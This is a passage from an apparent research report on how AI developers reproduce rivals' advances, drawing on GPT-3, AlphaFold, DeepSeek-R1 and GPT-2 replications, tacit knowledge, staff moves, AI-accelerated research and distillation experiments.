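| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20 billion | 9.3 × 10²² | 96 Nvidia A100s | 2 did most of the work | Clearly worse |
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | 175 billion | 4.3 × 10²³ | 992 Nvidia A100s | Core team of 11 | Close on most tasks |
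| BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 384 Nvidia A100s | Over 1,000 in the wider project | Similar, but not meant as a copy |

EleutherAI never built a model as large as the full GPT-3. Its larger model ran on twelve servers with eight chips each, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024). Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that the model gained far more from seeing five worked examples than GPT-3 models of similar size did, but its performance fell well short of the full GPT-3's.

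Meta had enough chips, and most of its trouble came from keeping them running. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures, and more than 100 machines taken out of service. Training also became unstable several times. The engineers then went back to a saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled. Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculates that the training program was running only 52 to 59% of the time.

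Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks, did worse on three and gave erratic results on the other three. With examples, it trailed GPT-3 on average. Meta's researchers had to guess at OpenAI's testing methods, and when they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, they could not reproduce its published score on one reading test.

### What held GPT-3's followers back

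In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied attempts to reproduce frontier results. He compared nine models, including GPT-3, using papers and conversations with developers to estimate the compute, cost and staff behind each. He counted a model as a replication if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

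Cottier estimates that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders could not have known that anyone had passed GPT-3. Cottier originally counted OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the paper, as the first successful replication, but he later wrote that he probably no longer would. If it doesn't count, replication took longer than 23 months.

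Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models before. Data and ideas mattered much less. Gathering the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, and compute for an average project cost roughly 31 times as much. A larger compute budget could partly make up for inexperience. With $2 million for compute, only three to seven leading laboratories could have rebuilt GPT-3 in 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done so, because they could afford more failed runs.

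DeepMind and Google faced a different obstacle. They already had the chips and the engineers, but they had to realize how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up its followers more than anything else, including donated compute and free software for training on many chips.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
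| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta therefore spent about an eighth as much on compute as OpenAI had, far below the 65% that Mansfield found for imitation in other industries. But most of the saving came from training later, on better chips. Meta's A100s could be up to six times as efficient as the chips OpenAI had used two years earlier, which explains most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run.

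Knowing GPT-3's design saved Meta surprisingly few experiments. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about three times as much on trials and other preliminary work as on its final run, and that Meta spent two and a half times as much as on its own. The margins of error are wide (the total for GPT-3 could be between $15 million and $130 million), but the comparison supports the view that followers still have to do much of the experimenting themselves. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* acknowledges that experiments can take ten times the resources of the final run.

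Meta also copied OpenAI's mistake of training too large a model on too little text. DeepMind showed in March 2022 that OpenAI and others had been making this mistake. Cottier calculated that a 15-billion-parameter model trained on about four times as much text would have matched GPT-3 with a third of the compute.

### AlphaFold 2

In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind outlined the design but withheld the exact network, the formulas that measured the model's errors during training, and the training methods. A team at the University of Washington set out to rebuild the model from the outline and published RoseTTAFold on July 15, 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method.

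By Epoch AI's reading of a chart, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match the real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Its team trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, using roughly half as many operations as AlphaFold 2. A small academic group could therefore recover most of the advance from an outline in under eight months. It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap came from the missing details and how much from less compute.

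When DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in full, it released code to run the model but not to train it. A group led by researchers at Columbia University wrote the training code, trained the model from scratch and, in 2022, released OpenFold, which was equally accurate. Reproducing AlphaFold 3 took less time. DeepMind described that model in May 2024 without releasing its code. The start-up Chai Discovery released a model of similar accuracy in September, and researchers at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November.

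### Reasoning models without a teacher

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 explained the reinforcement learning algorithm and the rewards, but left out the training questions, the code and many settings. Within days, researchers at Berkeley released TinyZero, which used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, and the run cost less than $30. A 0.5-billion-parameter model did not learn to do this, which fits the point that the starting model has to succeed some of the time.

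Larger attempts had a clear target. DeepSeek had also applied reinforcement learning directly to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47% on AIME. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University followed the published recipe with the same starting model, they got only 30%. They described how they closed the gap in March 2025, under the name DAPO:

- They changed how training treated answers that ran over the length limit, first ignoring them and later penalizing them gradually. These two changes added about nine points.
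- They let training raise the probability of unlikely words faster, so that the model kept trying new approaches. This added two points.
- They gave every word equal weight, so that long answers counted for more. This added one point.
- They skipped questions that the model always or never got right. This added eight points.

The final model scored 50% after half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. The missing details therefore accounted for about 17 points on this test, and outsiders found adequate substitutes within eight weeks of R1's release. These substitutes may differ from DeepSeek's own methods. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese start-up StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached 48% with a tenth of DeepSeek's steps by using the older algorithm that GRPO was meant to replace. The exact algorithm thus seems to matter less than a good base model and questions with answers a computer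 can check.

All these teams trained without a teacher model, but they started from pretrained models. Researchers led by the University of Washington later rewarded a related Qwen model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Alibaba had probably taught the model to reason during pretraining, and reinforcement learning mainly brought that ability out. Reproductions based on Qwen may therefore make the method look easier and cheaper than it would be with another starting model.

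Hugging Face began Open-R1 a week after R1 came out, to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. Open-R1's best-known models were trained on reasoning traces from R1, as were those of OpenThoughts, while s1 and Sky-T1 used traces from other models. Open-R1 matched one of the small models DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but it did not repeat the reinforcement learning at R1's scale.

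The research institute Ai2 went furthest in publishing its whole process. In November 2025, it released the data, code and intermediate versions of the model from every stage of Olmo 3's training. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The model was competitive with the best open-weight models of its size, despite training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI notes that part of this efficiency came from distillation, so the result doesn't show what the same budget would achieve without another model to learn from.

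Large firms may reproduce results much faster in private. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic rebuilt a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. He finds this rumor plausible.

### GPT-2 for a thousandth of the price

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has been rebuilt so often that it gives the best record of how reproduction costs fall. OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000. In 2024, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a reproduction that cost $672. In January 2026, his *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reported a better score than GPT-2's across 22 benchmarks after three hours on a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $73. By March 2026, his nanochat project needed 1.8 hours, or $43 at the same rental rate.

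Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, have tried to divide up the savings, Gundlach for the years up to the $672 run and Byrnes for the whole period to January 2026. Because the gains multiply, the percentages in the table show each gain's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 |
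|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10× (55%) | 6× (28%) |
| Better data and better use of it | 3× (26%) | 8× (33%) |
| Better learning algorithms | Not separated | 5× (25%) |
| Faster code and other gains | 2.25× (19%) | 2.5× (14%) |
| Total | About 68× | 600× |

Both estimates are rough. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and offers his numbers only as a plausibility check. Gundlach warns that his figures for prices and the amount of text OpenAI used could be off by a factor of four. His hardware figure is probably too high. It uses an H100 speed that, in the number format most developers then used for training, applies only when half of the model's weights are zero. At the chip's ordinary speed, the hardware gain is about 5.5-fold, close to Byrnes's estimate.

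Hardware explains almost none of the fall in cost since 2024. Karpathy used the same type of machine throughout, and its rent fell only from $28 to $24 an hour, while the training time fell from 24 hours to 1.8. The target changed slightly, from one benchmark to 22, but that can't account for a thirteenfold drop in training time.

According to the project's log, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a recent switch to a new public dataset from Nvidia reduced the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The next improvement, to 1.80 hours, came entirely from an AI agent that ran its own experiments on a smaller model. In seven identical runs with the new dataset, the average score narrowly beat GPT-2's, but three runs fell short.

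The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year up to January 2026. The cost of the final training run for a GPT-3-class model fell at almost the same rate, sevenfold in two years. At that pace, a follower four months behind the leader would pay only about a quarter less. This decline makes imitation cheap after several years, but it doesn't explain how firms can match a frontier model within months on a much smaller budget.

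### Whether small reproductions work at full scale

Most reproductions use far less compute than a frontier model, and some of the most valuable methods help little at that scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other known innovations added less than another factor of ten. Much of the rest came from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. A group with a few dozen chips could therefore copy such a method correctly and see little benefit.

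The best settings also change with scale. Karpathy found that a batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates) that suited a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one. A firm with only a small reproduction to learn from would have to find many such settings again at full size, where each trial is expensive.

Catching up also doesn't show that a group can produce the next advance, though one public competition offers some evidence. Since May 2024, contestants have tried to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted methods a further 3.0 times, and original ideas a further 1.6 times. Only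 one of the first 20 records rested on an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants gained most by copying published methods, then had to invent more as fewer were left to copy.

Further gains are expensive even at this tiny scale. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each additional 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in labor. But one early invention from the competition, a training algorithm called Muon, also works for much larger models. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it to train GLM-4.5.

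## What rivals learn from papers, from people and from knowing it can be done

The groups that rebuilt GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and R1 worked mainly from published descriptions, and all had to work out missing details themselves. Published descriptions are codified knowledge, which is whatever a person can put into words, equations, diagrams or code and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is what people haven't written down or can't. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but hardly anyone could explain how.

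Tacit knowledge differs from secret knowledge. A firm may keep a table of experimental results secret, but the results are written down, so a leak would give a rival all of them at once. An engineer's sense of when a training run is about to fail is tacit, and a leak can't transfer it.

### Lasers and bombs

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how a new gas laser spread from the Canadian military laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The Canadians published papers, gave talks and received visitors. Several people tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had got one to work that way.

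Often the missing detail was one that nobody had thought worth writing down. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes people who worked from a circuit diagram and put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve, but another filed them roughly to shape and a third used aluminum banister rail, and both of these rough versions worked.

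Everyone who succeeded in building the laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working one, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. Four of the 12 transfers that Collins traced came from staff moving long-term. Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

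*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a similar argument about a much larger technology: if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the study, draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who said that a new designer needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and failed. The original planners had also underestimated the practical work. In 1942 they designed the Los Alamos laboratory for about 40 people, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000.

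There is evidence on the other side. Some of the designers opposed a nuclear test ban, which gave them a reason to stress the value of experience. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, though most of those countries had little personal contact with an earlier program. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons experience had to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but never had to build it.

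MacKenzie accepts that newcomers can get much of the tacit knowledge they need from related work, such as civilian nuclear power. The same is probably true in AI. A firm that already trains large models has most of the skills it needs to copy a rival's next one, so the need for tacit knowledge should slow new entrants much more than established followers.

### What AI firms write down

| Subject | What firms often publish | What outsiders seldom learn |
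|---|---|---|
| Network design | The full design, if the weights are open | Which other designs failed |
| Optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) | The algorithm and its main settings | How the best settings change with scale |
| Reinforcement learning | The algorithm and the type of reward | The tasks and the programs that score them |
| Training data | The number of tokens and broad categories | Exact sources, filters and proportions |
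| Large training runs | Hardware, duration and sometimes a log | When to wait, restart or change a setting |

Data mixtures are easy to write down, so firms that leave them out of their papers usually do so by choice. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the share of each source, including 60% from a filtered crawl of the web and 3% from Wikipedia. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gave shares for only four broad categories: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. DeepSeek reported raising the share of mathematics and code for V3 but didn't give the new figures.

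Papers seldom report failed experiments, although knowing about them can save a follower months. DeepSeek's R1 paper is an exception. It describes two methods the team tried and dropped: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through a tree of possible next steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used similar methods. The paper adds that these failures don't prove the methods can't work, so a reader still has to decide whether the idea was wrong or DeepSeek didn't get it to work.

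Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) shows how know-how about keeping training stable can be written down as a rule. When the company used the Muon optimizer in a medium-sized model, some of the numbers inside the attention calculation grew large enough to threaten the run. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever those numbers pass a limit, then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. Any rival can now copy the rule. But Moonshot's engineers had to notice the problem and judge that it would get worse at full size, and rivals can't learn that skill from the report.

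Judging which small-scale results will hold at full scale is probably the hardest of these skills to write down. Researchers at a leading firm have seen many promising ideas fail in larger runs, while outsiders mostly read about those that succeeded. The physicists MacKenzie interviewed said their computer models left out some of the physics, so they similarly relied on experienced colleagues to judge which results to trust.

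### Who still publishes

OpenAI's disclosures shrank quickly after GPT-3. In 2023 the company withheld even GPT-4's size, citing competition and safety, and in 2024 it hid most of o1's reasoning from paying customers.

Other developers have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose about their models and found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The researchers also changed some criteria between editions, which may account for part of the drop.

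Chinese firms now publish many of the most detailed reports on large models, including those on R1 and Kimi K3, but firms' policies on openness can change. Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as one motive, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed releases.

A leading firm's method stays secret only until one capable rival works it out and publishes it, as DeepSeek did 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek's paper probably helped other rivals more than it helped OpenAI, which already had a working method.

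### What employees take with them

An engineer who changes jobs can bring a rival knowledge that papers leave out. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model before they founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind in April 2023. Mistral released its first model that September and reported that the model beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size. The founders' experience is the most plausible explanation for how a new company did this in only five months.

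Later cases are harder to interpret. In July 2025 Meta made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. He had helped to create ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, and Meta also hired several of his former colleagues. Muse Spark came out about nine months later and brought Meta back toward the frontier. But Meta was also buying huge amounts of compute, so the new staff can't account for all of the improvement. Tim Brooks, who had co-led OpenAI's video model Sora, moved to Google DeepMind in October 2024. Google announced its own video model, Veo 2, in December, but two months is probably too short for one new employee to have shaped it.

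DeepSeek's success suggests that a follower doesn't need many people from leading American firms. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they traced had studied and worked only in China. According to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which limits how much know-how reaches Chinese firms through people.

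The law does little to stop know-how from moving between firms. California, where many of the leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still protects specific confidential information, but employees may keep using their general skills.

Elon Musk's company xAI tested those limits when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other secrets to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version of the complaint in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the amended complaint focused on a presentation that the engineer Xuechen Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok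 4.

On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file the same claims again. She found xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She also wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

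The ruling suggests that a company will struggle to win such a case without direct evidence that its rival asked for secrets or knowingly received them. It doesn't settle how much firms learn from job interviews. A candidate can explain in general terms why a project succeeded, and the interviewer may learn a lot without receiving any documents.

### When AI does more of the research

The best public evidence on what a leader keeps to itself comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusually wide access to its internal data. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration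 to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

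Readers can't check much of the case for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. The missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

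A company has several reasons to keep such data private, so its explanation doesn't prove that rivals would gain much. But METR's access covered measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. A follower would learn from these which kinds of work produce results, which published papers tend to leave out.

If AI does more of the research, less of a firm's know-how may leave with its employees. An engineer who supervises hundreds of automated experiments may understand few of them in detail. Some of the skill would also be in an internal model that the firm doesn't sell and that a rival couldn't get by hiring the firm's staff.

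AI agents work through text and code, so automated research leaves a much fuller written record than work that relies on a person's hunches. That could turn tacit knowledge into written knowledge that is easier to search within the firm and easier to steal in bulk. Followers can also use AI, including the leader's public models, in their own research, but those models would be weaker than the leader's best, and followers would usually have less compute to run them.

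If a leader speeds up and its follower doesn't, the gap between them will keep growing for as long as the difference in pace lasts. Suppose that both gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the follower four months behind, and then the leader alone doubles its pace. After a year, the gap will have grown from less than 5 points to almost 19. The leader will have passed the follower's level eight months earlier, but the follower will need another 16 months to reach the leader's level at that point. METR's estimate doesn't show that this is happening, because followers may have sped up too.

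### Knowing that it can be done

Even if a leader publishes nothing, the demonstration effect can help its rivals by removing doubt that it can be done, showing researchers where to look and making it easier to raise money.

A rival's success can make a project worth funding. Suppose the project costs $100 million and would be worth $300 million if it worked. At a 20% chance of success, its expected value is $60 million, so a sensible firm turns it down. If a rival's success raises the firm's estimate of that chance to 80%, the expected value becomes $240 million. A hint about direction also saves time. A team that has three equally promising ideas and tests them one at a time, at four months each, needs eight months on average to find the one that works, but only four if it knows which idea the leader used.

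The laser's history supports the point about doubt, because its inventors went ahead despite assurances that the principle couldn't work. Most British scientists learned that it did work from a short note in the magazine *New Scientist* in January 1970, five months before the first journal article. Collins found that laboratories learned from the news what to attempt, but still needed personal contact to make the laser work.

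The atomic bomb is the most dramatic case. The Soviet Union had only a small project during the war. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb, and the country tested one four years later. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Hiroshima helps explain why the project suddenly became a priority, but it can't fully explain how fast the work went, because Soviet scientists knew much more than that a bomb was possible.

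Even the four-minute mile, the usual comparison, is ambiguous. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy became the second person to do it 46 days later. But Landy had already run 4:02 in 1952 and was training for the same goal, so he might have succeeded that summer anyway.

When OpenAI released o1, it showed rivals that a reasoning model was possible and named reinforcement learning as its method. Two months earlier, in July 2024, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. DeepSeek could therefore have known where OpenAI was heading for longer than the 69 days between the releases of o1-preview and its own R1-Lite. Since DeepSeek already had its own reinforcement learning algorithm, the news about o1 probably led it to put more people and compute into work it had already begun.

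### Borrowing or simultaneous discovery

A short gap between two firms may also come from independent work on the same problem, which is common in science. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently.

How much a short gap proves depends on how long both firms would have needed anyway. If two firms with no contact are each equally likely to succeed on any day of the same year, they will finish within 69 days of each other about a third of the time. A gap that short is even more likely with several rivals. The chance of two firms finishing within a day of each other is only about 0.5%, but it rises to 7% if both get models capable of the work in the same month.

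Two mathematical results of 2026 show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can develop infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force.

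On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI is unlikely to have started only when it saw Anthropic's announcement. Both firms may have had finished proofs and one hurried to release its own, or a rumor may have reached one of them earlier, but we can't tell which from the release dates.

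AI makes such cases harder to judge because it shortens the search. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. If a rumor that a problem has been solved, or a hint about the method, is enough to start a similar search, a rival could have its own proof within four days. The rival might have borrowed only the choice of problem and done all the mathematics itself.

Better evidence could separate the explanations:

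- Dated prompts, code and drafts would show whether a firm was using the decisive idea before it could have heard of the other's work.
- Two proofs or models that share an arbitrary choice, or the same mistake, are more likely to have a common source than two that share only the natural approach.
- Records of budgets and staff would show whether a firm began or expanded a project just after a rival's announcement.
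- Advances that a leader kept secret provide a comparison. If rivals match them as quickly as they match public ones, the demonstration effect must be small.

The laser comes close to a test of that last kind. The Canadians had built a more advanced version by the autumn of 1968 and kept it classified until 1970. Collins notes that a British defense laboratory and a French one built that version no more than six months behind them, which suggests that both did so before the public announcement. The British laboratory might have heard something through military channels. Neither laboratory had thought of the simpler version that the Canadians built first.

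## Experiments on distillation: what a student model gains

A follower can use published papers and new employees to learn how to train a model. Distillation supplies the training material, so a firm can distill the leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. Distillation is also easier to study than the other routes, because researchers can train the same student with and without a teacher and compare the results.

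### How distillation works

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) aimed to transfer what a large, slow model (the teacher) had learned to a model small enough to serve many users (the student). Ordinary training gives an image classifier only the correct label for each picture. A trained teacher also gives a probability to every wrong label. In the paper's example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The student can learn from such differences which things resemble each other.

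The probabilities of wrong answers are often so small that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised a setting called the temperature, T, which spreads the probabilities more evenly. A network gives each option a score, then converts the scores into probabilities:

**Probability of an option = e^(its score / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all options**

The table shows the effect on three invented scores.

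| Option | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 99.3% | 70% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.67% | 20% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 10% |

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the target. Distillation combines two losses:

**Soft loss = −sum of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)**

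**Total loss = λ × T² × soft loss + (1 − λ) × hard loss**

The soft loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, with both computed at the same raised temperature. The hard loss, computed at a temperature of 1, is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the hard loss much less weight. Raising the temperature weakens the soft loss's effect on the student's parameters by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies the soft loss by T² to compensate.

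In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it learned from the probabilities the large network gave to each digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. After they corrected its tendency to underestimate how often 3s occur, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognize them from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

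### What changes when a rival sees only text

Customers of a closed model usually receive its text without the probabilities behind each word. A rival has to treat each word the teacher chose as the correct label, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over many answers, this pushes the student in the same direction as training on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1, but with more noise. For example, if the teacher gives a word a 20% chance, a rival needs about 100 samples to estimate that chance to within roughly four percentage points, while access to the probabilities would give the exact figure.

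Reasoning traces make up for some of this loss. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which doesn't show the student how to solve the problem. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek used to train its students averaged about 6,100 tokens, so each one showed the student what to write next at thousands of points. Many makers of closed models now hide or summarize their models' traces for this reason.

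A student trained on the teacher's text also gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, after which it has to continue passages the teacher would probably never have written. Developers can address this by distilling on the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and training makes the student less likely to produce the tokens with low probabilities. This resembles reinforcement learning, but the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, so the method works best with an open-weight teacher or a firm's own model.

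A teacher can also act as a grader, which requires only text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, for some reasoning questions, DeepSeek used its V3 model to judge whether an answer was correct by comparing it with the known solution. For general requests, V3 compared pairs of answers, four times each and in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model. A follower could use a leader's model in the same way, copying its judgments more than its writing. DeepSeek found such grading reliable for short answers with a known solution, but less so for long or open-ended writing.

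### Early experiments: style without ability

In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 example answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reported that the student behaved much like its teacher in a preliminary evaluation and cost less than $600 to reproduce. Several similar projects followed, and some people concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

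Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better.

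On benchmarks, however, the students did no better than their base models in general knowledge, programming or factual questions, and sometimes did worse. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the student 81%. Raters without expert knowledge often missed the errors in the students' confident, well-organized answers.

The researchers also tried a narrower approach, using 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

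| Training data | 7B student's score | 13B student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a rival could copy a specific skill, but would need an enormous dataset or a better base model to copy ChatGPT broadly.

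### Reasoning models: large gains from few examples

DeepSeek's experiments in January 2025 gave a much more favorable result. The company fine-tuned six open-weight models on 804,745 examples, about 4.3 billion tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. It also trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
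|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
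| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

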